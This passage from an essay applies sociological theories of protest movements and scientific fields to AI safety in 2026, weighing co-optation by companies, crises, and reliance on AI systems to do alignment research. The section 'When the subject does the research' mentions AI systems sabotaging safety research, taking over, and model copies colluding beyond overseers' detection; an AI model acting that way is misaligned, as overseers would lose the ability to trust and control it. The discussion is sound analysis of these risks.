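AI safety has made great progress on the first of Gamson's two tests, acceptance by opponents. Bengio spoke at the Security Council and writes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, gave speeches very similar to his. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned, and that the heads of leading companies were calling for a slowdown.

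AI safety has won a good deal if it wanted companies and governments to test models for catastrophic risks, but much less if it wanted AI to advance more slowly. Benton would count merely holding progress to today's pace as a possible win, and Bengio thinks the companies have given safety research a lower priority. Judged by whether AI has slowed, the field looks co-opted in late 2026, because its opponents repeat its warnings but continue as before.

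If Goldstone was right that a crisis helps a protest group more than good organisation does, the AI incidents of 2026 should improve the field's chances. Bengio gives a counterexample. In 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Japan, the United States offered to place the weapon under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

The comparison with protest groups also assumes that the protesters and their opponents are different people. No one has suggested that any union in Gamson's sample came to own the company it opposed. But Amodei helped write the 2016 list of safety problems and now runs one of the companies that Bengio is asking people to leave.

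### When the subject does the research

Marks's hopes for alignment depend partly on each generation of AI systems helping people make the next one safe, a plan he describes in his exchange with Ngo about *What just happened?*. For this to work, each generation must be good enough at safety research to be useful, and must not sabotage that research or take over. Small improvements in today's models would matter a great deal under this plan, because those models will help train their successors.

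Ngo objects that nobody has a reliable way to tell how close a system is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed. He also worries that copies of the same model might cooperate in ways their overseers can't detect. A model that is better at alignment research will usually also be better at making AI more capable, which brings back the problem he started with.

The sociologists' theories draw on cases, such as Delbrück's work on phages, in which the thing being studied could not do research. Abbott, Frickel and Gross all assume that ideas spread through people, who need years of training and then want jobs and reputations. If AI does most of the research, a patron could buy computing time instead of persuading a generation of students, and the field's methods could spread without anyone making a career of them. The field's mission would then depend heavily on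 what the AI systems had learned to value, as well as on the people directing them.

How much absorption matters also depends on how quickly AI advances. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any living person may exist within the next couple of years, which is less time than most doctorates take. If he is right, professorships and degree programmes will change too slowly to have much influence on the outcome, but if such agents arrive twenty years later than that, departments will have plenty of time to decide what AI safety becomes.
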